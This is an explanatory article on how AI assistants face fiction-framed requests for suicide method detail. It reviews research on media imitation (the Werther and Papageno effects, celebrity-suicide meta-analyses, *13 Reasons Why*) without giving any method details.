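# Requests for suicide and self-harm methods framed as fiction: what research on imitation implies for AI assistants

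## What is being asked when someone wants a suicide method for a story?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write a lot of fiction, and some of it concerns suicide. For example, a novelist whose main character, a schoolteacher, dies by suicide might ask an assistant for a chapter covering his last week at school, his death, the phone call to his daughter, and the winter that follows. She might also ask for a description of the method accurate enough that a doctor reading the novel would find no mistakes.

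Both requests have a fictional frame, since she presents them as material for a story, as other people do for a script, a game or a role-play, but they are requests for different things. The chapter is a depiction of a character's suicide (or, in another book, self-harm), with the causes, feelings and consequences. The accurate account is method detail, which means information about how to carry out suicide or self-injury that is specific enough to act on. An assistant could write the whole chapter without the account, or the account without the chapter, and someone who wasn't writing a novel could still use the account.

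Readers who are thinking about suicide can reach a trained person at any hour by calling or texting 988 in the United States or by contacting Samaritans in the UK.

### Suicide, suicidal thoughts and self-injury

The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), on its page *Suicide*, defines suicide as death caused by injuring oneself with intent to die. A suicide attempt involves the same intent but may not result in death or even injury. Suicidal ideation means thinking about, considering or planning suicide. *Psychological, social, and neurobiological correlates of non-suicidal self-injury and suicidal behavior* (Zhang and Sun, 2026), a review of research on adolescents, describes it as ranging from a passive wish to be dead to active planning.

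Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberate damage to one's own body tissue without any intent to die. Zhang and Sun estimate that 22% of adolescents worldwide do this at some point in their lives, and they describe its main function as managing emotion. Some researchers use "self-harm" only for injury without suicidal intent and others include suicide attempts, so two studies of "self-harm" may have counted different things. Intent is also hard to measure, particularly in school surveys that rely on a single question. A character who injures herself is not necessarily suicidal, and neither is a person who asks about her. But the two behaviours overlap in the same people, and self-injury is a marker of higher risk of later suicidal thoughts and attempts.

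### From theme to method detail

Fiction can treat suicide at four levels of detail. At the first, suicide is only a theme. The reader learns that a teacher died by suicide, for example, or follows him through weeks of thinking about it. At the second, the story implies a method, perhaps through what the neighbours avoid mentioning. At the third, it names the method, usually in a word or two. At the fourth, it gives detail that someone could act on, such as quantities, sequence or timing.

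Only the top step counts as method detail here, but the line between it and the step below is not sharp, because an added detail that is useless to one reader may be enough for another. A conversation can also move up the steps without anyone planning it. The novelist asks for the scene to feel more real, then to be more exact, and each request goes only slightly beyond the last.

Media researchers draw similar distinctions. *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues, 2010) coded 497 articles from 11 Austrian newspapers. It recorded separately whether an article dealt mainly with suicidal thoughts that led to no act, which method it reported, whether the headline gave the method, and whether the text amounted to a step-by-step guide. *Is the narrative the message?*, a study of 6,367 print reports in Toronto between 2011 and 2014,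 used a coarser scheme, classing a report of a non-celebrity's death as potentially harmful if it included the method at all. A finding based on that category cannot show whether a detailed account would be more harmful than a one-word mention, or by how much.

### The requester and the audience

The novelist's requests could harm the person who asks the assistant (the requester) or the people who later read or watch the finished work (the audience). The requester reads the answer within seconds, probably alone, and no editor reviews it first. The audience may number in the thousands and may not see the work until years later.

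The novelist and her readers need not face the same danger. If the account of the teacher's death stays in her notes and never goes into the book, only she has read it. If she writes the scene from what she already knows, her readers may get method detail that no assistant supplied. A chapter without method detail contains nothing the novelist could act on, but it might still affect a vulnerable reader by making the teacher's death look like the natural end of his troubles.

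Most research on imitation concerns the audience. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, reviewed 108 papers on newspapers, television and film, of which 78 dealt with real deaths and 20 with fictional ones. The people at risk in that literature are readers and viewers of published or broadcast material, whereas someone who asks an AI assistant for a method receives an answer written for them. The review also excluded work on the internet and social media. Applying its findings to a requester therefore takes an extra step of inference.

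### Werther and Papageno

The Werther effect is a rise in suicides or attempts after the media report or portray a suicide. The American sociologist David Phillips coined the term in *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974) for a pattern he found in British and American figures from 1947 to 1968. Suicides rose just after newspapers publicised a suicide, and rose more when the publicity was heavier. The rise was mostly confined to the area where the story had run. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim had argued in 1897 that imitation was too rare to change a society's suicide rate.

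The Werther effect is named after Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), which ends with its hero's suicide. Admirers of the book dressed in Werther's blue tailcoat and yellow waistcoat, and some cities banned it in the belief that readers were also copying his death. Domaradzki repeats as fact that numerous suicides across Europe followed the novel, but the historical evidence is thin. Searches of letters and old newspapers have found a few scattered deaths that someone linked to the book, often because a copy lay near the body. The same newspapers ran far more articles deploring a wave of Werther suicides than reports of any particular one. There are no reliable suicide figures for the period, so the question can't be settled now, and the case for the Werther effect has to rest on modern data.

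Its counterpart, the Papageno effect, is a fall in suicidal thoughts or behaviour after stories of people who survive a suicidal crisis. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues introduced the term in their Austrian study, naming the effect after the bird-catcher in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* (1791). Papageno becomes suicidal when he fears he has lost his love, Papagena, but three boys show him other ways of coping, and he lives. According to the World Health Organization's advice to journalists, *Preventing suicide* (2023), more suicides often follow widely circulated stories of a death by suicide, while stories of overcoming a crisis can lead to fewer.

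So different depictions of suicide may have different effects. The novelist could also write a story about suicide in which the teacher gets through the night.

### How researchers measure a rise

Studies of imitation often report a rate ratio, which is the rate of an event after exposure divided by the rate expected without it. A ratio of 1.00 means no change, and 1.13 means the rate was 13% higher than expected. Researchers have to estimate the expected rate because they can't observe the same period without the exposure. One method is an interrupted time series, in which they fit the trend before the exposure, project it forward, and compare the projection with what happened.

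In an invented example, hospitals in one region treat 82 suicide attempts in January, 84 in February, and two more each month until they reach 100 in October. At the start of November, a television drama shows a suicide attempt. On that trend, November would have 102 attempts, but the hospitals count 115. The rate ratio is 115 ÷ 102, or about 1.13. A researcher who ignored the trend and compared November with the average of the previous ten months (91) would get 1.26, making the apparent increase 26% instead of 13%.

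Even the ratio of 1.13 is uncertain at this scale. If attempts occur independently, a month with 102 expected will typically land about ten above or below that number, and chance alone would produce a month of 115 or more roughly one time in ten. In a country ten times the size, 1,150 attempts against an expected 1,020 would be very hard to attribute to chance. The increase could still have some other cause that arose in the same month, and nobody could tell from the totals whether any of the extra patients had watched the programme. Effects of this size are realistic. The trial report *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* cites a 13% increase in suicides after media reports of celebrities' suicides.

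### Who sends such requests

Most people who ask an assistant for fiction presumably want fiction. Such requests are common in WildChat, a public collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share in exchange for free access. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that more than a third of over 500,000 English conversations in WildChat's first release involved some form of fiction, including role-play, worldbuilding and fan fiction as well as stories and scripts. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) used a later, much larger release and counted only story generation, which made up 10.8% of classified prompts. WildChat's users are not a representative sample, and neither figure isolates stories about suicide.

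Some of the people who ask about suicide for a story will be professional writers, and many more will be amateurs. Others will be students who have to write a scene or discuss an assigned text. Bereaved people may use a story to approach a death they did not witness, and may want to know exactly how it happened for reasons unrelated to wanting to die.

People at risk plausibly ask too. The best evidence about them predates chatbots. In *Exposure to, and searching for, information about suicide and self-harm*, Mars, Heron and colleagues (2015) surveyed 3,946 people aged 21 in a long-running British study. They found that 8.2% had searched online for information about self-harm and 7.5% for information about suicide. *Online harms?*, a later UK study, cites a further result from the same research: searching for a method was eight times as common among those with a history of self-harm as among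 those without. People who search for methods are therefore not a cross-section of the public. It is uncertain how far this applies to questions about characters, since a novelist has a reason to ask that few of those 21-year-olds would have had.

Some writers are themselves at risk of suicide. NIMH reports that 5.5% of American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, as did 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25. These figures are approximate because the underlying survey had a low response rate. If novelists are like everyone else in this respect, similar proportions of them had such thoughts that year. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, mentions a writer who has published an essay about questioning a chatbot while he was actively thinking about suicide, using a pretext that hid why he wanted to know.

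A person's risk can also change during the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz describe risk as a spectrum along which people move toward crisis and back, sometimes within a single exchange. Even clinicians who know a patient's history cannot predict the outcome with any certainty. The primer quotes Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four in a hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. An assistant usually knows much less than a clinician, perhaps only a few lines about a schoolteacher.

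Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls users' intentions "often genuinely ambiguous" in its December 2025 post *Protecting well being of users*, and lists fiction among the test scenarios in which intent is unclear. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. A request about a character may contain no such indicator.

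Detection is even harder because these cases are rare. A detector that caught 90% of those 1,500 people and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and nearly 10,000 by mistake. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing detection to medical tests for rare diseases, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even when they are highly accurate.

An assistant that receives the novelist's two requests must therefore answer without knowing who she is, what state she is in, or how much of the answer will reach a reader. The questions are whether the fictional framing makes method detail any safer to give, for her or her readers, and how much of what a writer needs depends on that detail.

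## Do news reports of suicide lead to more suicides?

After news reports of a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population tend to rise by about a tenth over the next month or two. Researchers have not found a comparable effect from ordinary news about suicide, and stories about people who come through a suicidal crisis may slightly reduce suicidal thoughts in vulnerable readers. Nearly all of this evidence concerns real deaths and recoveries, so it applies to the novelist and her schoolteacher only by analogy. But researchers have studied news far more than fiction, and most of their ideas about how imitation works come from that research.

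### Front-page suicides, 1947 to 1967

Phillips began with suicides reported on the front page of the *New York Times*. American death statistics were monthly, so he compared the number of suicides in the month of each story (or the next month, if the story ran after the 23rd) with the average for the same month in the previous and following years. Using the same month removes the effect of the seasons, and averaging the years on either side removes a steady trend. In November 1965, for example, 1,710 Americans died by suicide. The average for November 1964 (1,639) and November 1966 (1,665) was 1,652, so there were 58 more deaths than expected.

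He did this for 35 stories, which fell into 33 months. Suicides exceeded the expected number in 26 of those months and fell short in seven. If the stories had had no effect, the chance of seeing at least that many increases would have been less than one in a thousand. On average, there were about 37 more suicides than expected per story.

The timing of the extra deaths also fitted an effect of news coverage. When a story ran in the first half of a month, almost all the extra deaths over two months came in that same month, but when it ran later, more than half came in the next. Heavier coverage went with larger rises, though this pattern rests on few cases. There were 25 extra deaths when the *New York Daily News* kept a story off its front page and nearly 200 when it ran one there for four days, but the four-day group contains only one publicized suicide, Marilyn Monroe's, and the two-day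 and three-day groups contain two each. Suicides in England and Wales rose by an average of 13.5% after American front-page stories that the *Daily Mirror* also carried, but there were only two such stories.

Phillips considered three other explanations for the rise. If public grief were the cause, suicides should also rise after a president dies, but they rose after five such deaths and fell after three, which is close to chance. Coroners who had just read about a suicide might have been more likely to record a doubtful death as one, but then recorded accidents and homicides should have fallen, and he reported no sign that they did. Durkheim had suggested that imitation only hastens suicides that would have happened anyway. Phillips found no matching dip in the following months, though he accepted that stories might have brought some deaths forward by longer than that.

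Phillips accounted less well for the economy. *Imitation and Suicide* (1984) extended his data to 1977 and pointed out that prominent suicides, like other suicides, may be more common in years when the economy is bad. After allowing for this, it found that suicides rose only after the suicides of celebrities. Later research has largely kept this distinction between celebrities and other people.

### What 31 studies show together

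The best summary of the evidence since then is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies into one estimate. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, found 31 studies that counted deaths by suicide before non-fictional media reports and for up to two months after them. They judged 11, including Phillips's, to be at serious risk of bias, often because the study had too little data from before the reports or did not properly account for trends and other events. The main analyses use the other 20.

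| What the media reported | What the researchers counted | Studies | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 28 days |
| The method of a celebrity's suicide | Suicides by the same method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 28 days |
| Suicide in general | All suicides, for each additional report | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 1 day |

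The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. An interval that includes 1.00, like the last one, is compatible with no effect.

The 13% rise after celebrity suicides is large for something as brief as a news story. The researchers cite a 6% rise in suicides with the global financial crisis of 2009, although that lasted longer. The true average is probably somewhat below 13%, because studies with weak or null results seem to be missing from the published literature, which would inflate the estimate. Three of the 14 studies concerned the same American entertainer, and dropping two of them lowers the estimated rise to 10%. Adding the studies at serious risk of bias also lowers it to 10%.

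Results varied widely around this average. Suicides rose by 17% after the deaths of entertainers and by 8% after the deaths of other celebrities, a group that included regional politicians and, in one Austrian study, a hotel owner. The researchers say there is no single true effect, since the size of the rise probably depends on how well known the person was, how attached people felt to them and how responsibly the media covered the death.

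The result most relevant to method detail is that deaths by the method the celebrity had used rose by 30%. This estimate is steadier than the one for all suicides. It increased only to 32% when the researchers added a weaker study, and tests found no clear sign of missing results. But like the estimate for all suicides, it varies a good deal between studies, and nothing the researchers measured explained why.

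All 11 studies looked at celebrity deaths whose method the media had reported. None compared them with similar deaths whose method the media had withheld, so the 30% figure can't show how many deaths withholding the method would have prevented. Like the categories in the Toronto study, the figure also doesn't separate a one-word mention of the method from a detailed account. The researchers also left out studies of newly emerging methods, which readers may first learn about from a news report.

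Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues concluded that guidelines for responsible reporting are the best available response. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) has since reviewed whether such guidelines work.

### Why ordinary reporting shows no rise

The pooled estimate in the third row of the table is almost exactly 1, which means almost no change in suicides after news reports. It comes from five studies that covered thousands of reports. One in Hong Kong, for example, tracked 6,308 newspaper items over more than seven years and compared the number of items each day with the number of suicides the next day. These results are evidence against the claim that any mention of suicide spreads it, at least for ordinary news.

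Still, the null result doesn't rule out an effect from heavy coverage. The ratio is for one additional report, whereas the celebrity ratio is for an event and all the coverage that followed. If each report multiplied the risk by 1.008, the top of the interval, ten extra reports would raise suicides by about 8%. Also, three of the five studies came from Taiwan and one from Hong Kong, and most tracked suicides only through the next day.

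The bigger problem is that these studies count every item about suicide the same way, whether it is a report of a death, a debate about prevention or an interview with someone who recovered. If some items raise the number of suicides and others lower it, the effects could cancel out in the total. There is some evidence that the effects differ in this way. In the Toronto study, *Is the narrative the message?*, suicides rose after reports with potentially harmful narratives, fell after reports about people who had survived a crisis, and did not change after reports of neither kind. The Austrian newspaper study of 2010 found a similar split, with rises after reports that described a method or repeated myths about suicide.

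Other research on routine coverage is mixed. Wilson Quarterly's *Coverage that Kills* summarises a 2006 study of six American cities by Daniel Romer and colleagues, which attributed about 2.5% of suicides to local news coverage. Among people aged 25 to 44, though, coverage was associated with fewer deaths. Phillips describes a 1967 study of seven cities where newspapers had gone on strike, which found that suicides did not fall when there were no papers to report them. This suggests that everyday reporting does not have a large effect, although a strike would do little to test the effect of a celebrity's death unless one occurred during it.

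Emura, Kanata and colleagues (2025), in *Sex and age differences in the association between routine suicide newspaper reporting*, matched 1,205 Japanese newspaper articles with 1,081 admissions after suicide attempts at a single Tokyo hospital between 2012 and 2019. They compared admissions in the week from publication with those in the week before. The changes had no significant link to the age, sex or fame of the person who had died. They were linked to the method reported, but not consistently. After reports of one method, admissions rose among women and fell among men. Because the study covered one hospital and many subgroups, this result is better treated as a question for other researchers than as a revision of the earlier findings.

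If fiction works like news, what a chapter says about the schoolteacher's death may matter a great deal, and the chapter is not dangerous simply because it is about suicide.

### How a report could lead to another death

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues discuss three ways a news report could lead to a suicide. The first is identification, in which a reader sees something of himself in the person who died, or admires that person, and takes the death as an example. The second is normalisation, in which repeated coverage may make suicide look like an accepted way of dealing with trouble. The third is information about the method. A reader can learn about a method from a report, or the report can bring it to mind more readily when he is already thinking about suicide.

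Identification may explain the larger rise after the deaths of entertainers, since audiences often feel that they know them. The spread of information may explain the rise in suicides by the same method, but identification could also explain it, because someone who takes a celebrity's death as an example may copy the method too. No study in the meta-analysis measured any of these mechanisms directly. The Tokyo study found no sign that people responded more to the deaths of those who resembled them.

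The meta-analysis gives some reason to think that method information isn't the whole explanation. Some people who would have died anyway might switch to the celebrity's method, but switching alone can't explain why the total number of suicides rises. Suppose that the method accounts for a quarter of all suicides in a country. A 30% rise in deaths by that method would add 7.5% to the total, and the rest of a 13% rise would have to come from people who used other methods. But if the method accounted for more than about 43% of suicides, the rise in deaths by that method could produce the whole increase.

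Leaving out the method can block the third route, but it doesn't stop a reader from identifying with the teacher and concluding that his death solved something. Whether a reader does so depends on how the novelist tells the story.

### Can population figures show imitation?

The main objection to this research is that most of it is ecological, meaning it compares totals for whole populations. As in the invented example of the television drama, researchers can't tell from totals who saw the report, and they can't rule out another cause. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues accept that their studies cannot establish causation.

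The usual reply is that the pattern is hard to explain without imitation. Bollen and Phillips, in *Imitative Suicides* (1982), used daily figures to answer the criticism that monthly totals were too coarse. They found that American suicides rose after television news covered a suicide heavily, but not before, and that the effect probably lasted no more than ten days. A recession is unlikely to explain such a brief rise right after a broadcast. It also isn't obvious why a recession, or general unhappiness, would produce a larger rise in the one method that the celebrity had used.

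*Suicide and the news and information media* (Pirkis, 2018) makes the same kind of argument from newspaper studies. Of the 56 studies it covers, 42 were ecological and 13 looked at individuals. The great majority found an association, which tended to be stronger when coverage was heavier. The individual studies help with the objection because researchers can ask people what coverage they have seen or show it to them. But suicide is too rare to study in a small group, so these studies usually measure suicidal thoughts or mood instead. They have found harmful effects mainly in people who had already thought about suicide.

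In interviews for *Young adult perspectives on media content related to suicide in South India* (2026), participants described fear, bad dreams and going over the stories again afterwards, and some avoided such news altogether. Two who had recently had suicidal thoughts said that the coverage could trigger them. These accounts can't show that a report caused an attempt, but they do show that news reports reach people at risk and distress some of them.

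Even so, the ecological findings have not always held up. *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986) examined 38 nationally televised stories from 1973 to 1979. In the week or so after the broadcasts, 1,666 American teenagers died by suicide, about 7% more than the expected 1,555, and the rise was larger when more networks carried the story. Kessler, Downey and Milavsky (1988) extended the period to 1984 in *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicides* and found no significant association over the longer period. From 1981 onwards, teenage suicides fell after such newscasts. They also argued that the earlier rise lacked the features one would expect from imitation.

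A finding that reverses with five more years of data is a poor basis for a general rule about television news. The reversal casts less doubt on the findings about celebrities, which come from many countries and several decades. Imitation seems the most likely explanation for the rise in suicides after a famous person's suicide, because the rise is quick, appears in many places and is larger for suicides by the same method. The evidence doesn't show whether routine news reports lead to more suicides.

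Researchers still rely on the 2020 estimates. *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* (2026) cites the 13% and 30% figures as its example of the Werther effect. *When severe violence becomes a script* (2026), which is about a different kind of violence, uses suicide as the best-established case of imitation.

### Stories of recovery

The first evidence for the Papageno effect, like the evidence for the Werther effect, came from comparing news stories with suicide figures. In the Austrian study of 2010, suicides fell slightly after newspapers ran stories about people who had thought about suicide but had not acted on it. By 2022, four studies had compared such stories with suicide figures. Three pointed to fewer deaths, and one found no association.

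Researchers can ethically assign people at random to see recovery stories. A randomised trial avoids the ecological objection, because the researchers know who saw the story and chance alone decides who did. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combined the individual data from eight such trials with 2,350 participants. Some participants read an article or watched a video, usually about someone who had coped with a suicidal crisis. The others saw something of similar length on an unrelated subject, such as vaccination or a local building project.

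The main analysis covered participants in six trials who were more vulnerable at the start. Those who had seen a recovery story scored lower on suicidal thoughts than the comparison group, by 0.22 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39). This effect is small, meaning that the average person who saw a story would score lower than about 59% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no difference. Among all participants in the same trials, the difference was only 0.06 of a standard deviation and could easily be due to chance. The stories did not measurably change people's willingness to seek help.

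There are reasons to be cautious about even the small effect. Participants often counted as vulnerable just for scoring in the upper half of their trial. The researchers had registered a plan to compare results across levels of vulnerability, and only later decided to focus on the vulnerable group. Members of the team had also run all eight trials, all in Austria or Australia. The longest follow-up was four weeks, and the outcome was suicidal thoughts, which most people who have them never act on.

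These trials compared a recovery story with no suicide story, so they can't show how a story in which the schoolteacher gets through the night would compare with one in which the schoolteacher dies. They do suggest that the recovery version is unlikely to do harm. All the recovery stories left out details of suicidal acts, so a writer could tell that version without any method detail. It would also be realistic. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, who led much of this research, told Nieman Lab that suicidal thoughts are far more common than attempts, so stories of recovery are everywhere.

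The best evidence on actual deaths comes from a study of a song that the American rapper Logic released in April 2017. Its title was the phone number of the national crisis line, now also reachable on 988. In the song, a caller tells the counsellor that he doesn't want to live. In the video, a bullied young man calls the line and his life slowly improves. In *Association of Logic's hip hop song "1-800-273-8255" with Lifeline calls and suicides*, Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021) used Twitter posts to identify the 34 days when the song got the most attention, which came after its release and after performances at two televised award shows. They compared calls to the line and suicides on those days with the numbers expected from earlier trends.

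The crisis line received 9,915 more calls than expected, an increase of 6.9% (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 9.2%). There were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a decrease of 5.5% (0.8% to 10.1%). The researchers adjusted for several celebrity deaths and for a television drama about suicide released shortly before.

The increase in calls is convincing. It was largest after the performance that drew the most sustained attention, and it remained when the researchers changed their assumptions. The fall in deaths is much less certain. It was significant only when the analysis combined the three main events, and it was no longer significant when the researchers added two smaller ones, the release of the video and news coverage of the song's apparent effect. The three-event analysis deserves more weight because the researchers planned it from the start and ran the five-event version as an extra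 check. Still, confirming an effect of this size on deaths would require evidence from more than one song.

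## Do fictional suicides have the same effect?

Fictional suicides may have the same effect, but the evidence is much weaker than for news. In 2017, after Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a teenager's suicide, more young people died by suicide in the United States and Ontario than researchers' models had predicted. Researchers still disagree about whether the series was the cause. Studies of older television dramas have produced conflicting results, and the main review of this research includes no studies of novels.

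### Twelve studies of television drama

That review, *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021), is by several of the researchers who pooled the studies of news. They looked for studies that counted suicides or suicide attempts in a population before and after a fictional portrayal, and found six on deaths and six on attempts. As with news, they rated each study's risk of bias and based their main results on those with lower risk, which left only two studies on deaths and two on attempts.

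| What the researchers counted | Studies pooled | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | Variation beyond chance (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides | The 2 better studies | 1.18 (1.09 to 1.27) | 29% |
| Suicides | All 6 | 1.18 (1.00 to 1.40) | 92% |
| Suicide attempts | The 2 better studies | 1.33 (0.84 to 2.09) | 92% |
| Suicide attempts | All 6 | 1.25 (1.07 to 1.47) | 73% |

I² estimates how much of the variation in results between studies reflects real differences rather than chance. When I² is high, the average may not describe individual studies well.

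The 18% rise in the first row is based on two studies of *13 Reasons Why*, one in the United States and one in Ontario. It is therefore an estimate of what followed a single series, and it doesn't show that fictional suicides in general have a larger effect than celebrity suicides, which were followed by a 13% rise. Members of the review team had led both studies, so they could rerun each analysis to allow for the month of advertising before the release, but the pooled figure is not an independent check on their earlier work.

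Adding the four weaker studies of deaths left the estimate at 1.18, but the interval then reached 1.00. Only one of those four, on a German series, found a rise. For attempts, the two better studies differed so much that the interval runs from a 16% fall to more than a doubling. Adding the weaker studies narrowed the interval enough to exclude 1.00, but this result deserves little weight because it is significant only when studies at serious risk of bias are included.

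The reviewers also saw signs that some studies were missing from the literature, probably on deaths and possibly on attempts. All six estimates for attempts were above 1.00, which could mean that dramas lead to more attempts or that researchers who found no effect did not publish.

Nine of the twelve studies date from the last century, and the other three are about *13 Reasons Why*. As with news, the before-and-after counts that the review pooled can't show whether the people who died or attempted suicide had seen the programme. The reviewers suspect that the older results are mixed because the stories varied. One American study covered 15 soap opera storylines from 1977, only two of which involved a fatal attempt. Two other studies looked at *The Befrienders*, a 1972 BBC series about the work of Samaritans. Finding no rise after programmes like these does not show that a story centred on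 one character's suicide is harmless. The reviewers' explanation is plausible, but they reached it after seeing the results, and they have very few stories of that kind to test it on.

The psychologist Christopher Ferguson had reached the opposite conclusion in a meta-analysis published online in 2018 and in print in 2019. He found no evidence that people imitate suicides in fiction, and concluded that such portrayals have no effect on suicidal behaviour. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues object that he combined laboratory experiments with population studies, and symptoms of depression with deaths. They add that he left out several key studies and did not assess the quality of those he included in a structured way. The first objection is the most serious, because it is hard to say what an average of viewers' moods after a film and a country's suicides after a broadcast would measure.

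Still, the stricter review does not refute Ferguson on fiction in general. Its selection left it with only one series, and the studies of deaths after that series were published only after his paper had appeared online. In *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, their 2019 study of the series, Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues accepted that research had not consistently linked fictional portrayals to suicides, though they thought Ferguson's conclusion too strong.

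### What happened after *13 Reasons Why*

The Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*, adapted from a bestselling 2007 novel, is about Hannah Baker, a 17-year-old who dies by suicide and leaves 13 recordings for the people she holds responsible. Netflix released all 13 episodes on 31 March 2017. Suicide prevention organisations objected that the series showed her death explicitly, made seeking help look useless and suggested that her suicide did some good. The makers had expected the explicit scene to put viewers off suicide. Netflix later removed it.

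Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix’s 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, used monthly American death records from 2013 to 2017. They tested whether the suicide rate in April 2017 rose above the level predicted by its trend and seasonal pattern. Among 10- to 17-year-olds, the rate was 28.9% higher than expected (95% confidence interval 9% to 53%) and the highest of any month in the five years. Suicides among adults did not change significantly. Neither did homicides, which the researchers checked because a general social disturbance that raised suicides might have raised homicides too.

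They also used a second model to forecast each month's rate from earlier months. According to this model, about 195 more 10- to 17-year-olds than expected died by suicide between April and December, and only 58 of the extra deaths came in April. The rate was also significantly above the forecast in March, when the series was available for at most one day.

Bridge and colleagues had expected a larger effect on girls, since Hannah is a girl, but they found a 35% rise among boys and a 15% rise among girls that was not significant. The interval for girls runs from an 11% fall to a 50% rise, which includes the figure for boys, so the study does not show that boys reacted while girls did not. The researchers also point out that a male character makes a serious suicide attempt at the end of the series.

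Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2019) used the same national records, going back to 1999, and looked at ages 10 to 19. They estimated when people had watched the series by counting posts about it on Twitter and Instagram. Interest peaked in April and had almost gone by the end of June. Over those three months, suicides were 13.3% above the forecast (5.5% to 21.1%), or about 94 extra deaths. The increase was 12.4% among boys and 21.7% among girls, with no significant change in older age groups. The two American teams agree that suicides rose among the young but differ about girls. Because they largely counted the same deaths, their agreement is weaker support than two independent findings would be.

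Evidence from another country would help more. Sinyor, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Suicides in Young People in Ontario*, counted 264 suicides among people under 30 in Ontario, Canada, between April and December 2017, 18% more than the forecast of 224. But the numbers are small, and under a second model the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

The timing and ages also fit poorly with the series as the cause. Suicides in Ontario were in line with the forecast in April, and the highest count came in October. The researchers suggest that some young people may have identified with the series when the school year began, but they accept that the October peak may be unrelated. Compared with the previous three years, suicides rose as much among people in their twenties as among teenagers. In the United States, suicides had not risen among older people, which was one of the better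 reasons for suspecting the series.

Hospital records gave a similar but smaller result. In *Emergency department visits for self-harm in adolescents* (2021), Sinyor, Mallia and colleagues found that visits for self-harm across Ontario were 6.4% above the forecast in the three months after the release, mainly because visits by females increased. Total visits were about a fifth higher than in the same months of 2016, and they had risen in every age group. Most of that increase was therefore part of a longer trend, and a slightly different estimate of the trend could make the remaining 6.4% larger or remove it.

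### Why a rise in March matters

Daniel Romer, research director of the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, is the main critic of these findings. In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, Romer (2020) reanalyzed Bridge and colleagues' data with a different model. He confirmed that suicides among boys rose in April 2017, but found that they had risen just as much in March, when the series was available only on the last day of the month. The series can't have caused the March rise. Whatever did cause it may have continued into April and caused that rise too.

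Bridge and colleagues replied in *Formal Comment* (2020) that Netflix had spent March advertising the series to young people. They had allowed for this in their original study by running the analysis with March counted as before the release, counted as after it, and left out. All three analyses gave similar results. This makes it more certain that April was unusual compared with earlier months, but it doesn't explain the high rate in March.

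Advertising seems an unlikely explanation. Romer (2020) argued in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* that the trailers would have to be about as harmful as the series. He also cited evidence that few people were paying attention in March. Twitter discussion increased in April, and a study of Google searches found no noticeable increase in searches about suicide before 6 April. Searches rose by 19% over the three weeks after the release, according to *Suicide portrayal in the Canadian media*, but people were looking for crisis lines as well as ways to die. Another study that Romer cites found no change in conversations with a crisis text line in the month before the release, and a sharp fall soon afterwards.

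Among girls, Romer found a small rise in April that was not significant, and no rise in March. He considered this a more convincing sign of possible imitation than the result for boys. In his later reply, he wrote that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues had found no association for girls when they tested April alone. But their paper reports a 27% rise for girls that month (6% to 48%), although it was no longer significant after they transformed the data as a robustness check.

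### How the choice of trend changes the answer

The second dispute is about the months after April. Youth suicide in the United States had been rising for years before the series, so any estimate of extra deaths depends on how many were expected from the existing trend. Bridge and colleagues' second model extends the recent trend in a straight line. If the trend was getting steeper, a straight line would predict too few deaths, and the ordinary increase would look like an effect of the series.

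Romer argued that this is what happened. When he fitted a curve to the figures for boys, the significant increase over the three months from April disappeared. He also noted that suicides among young men rose by 20% between 2016 and 2017, which he thought was too much for one television series to explain.

His method can also lead to the opposite mistake, counting part of a real effect as trend. He fitted the curve to all 60 months, including the nine after the release, so any lasting rise caused by the series would bend the curve upwards. The 20% increase between the two years has the same problem, because most of 2017 came after the release.

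An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a region has 100, 104, 108 and 112 suicides in four successive periods, and 126 in the period after a drama. A straight line through the first four points predicts 116 for the fifth, which leaves 10 extra deaths. A curve fitted to all five points reaches about 125, which leaves one extra death. We can't tell from the figures alone whether the drama caused 10 deaths or the trend was already accelerating. The example exaggerates the problem, since Romer had data for many more months before the release than after it, but his choice of model also pushes the estimate down.

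Bridge and colleagues also criticized Romer for ignoring the known seasonal variation in youth suicide rates. He replied that he saw no seasonal cycle in the data after removing the trend, and that ignoring the seasons would make a spring effect easier to find.

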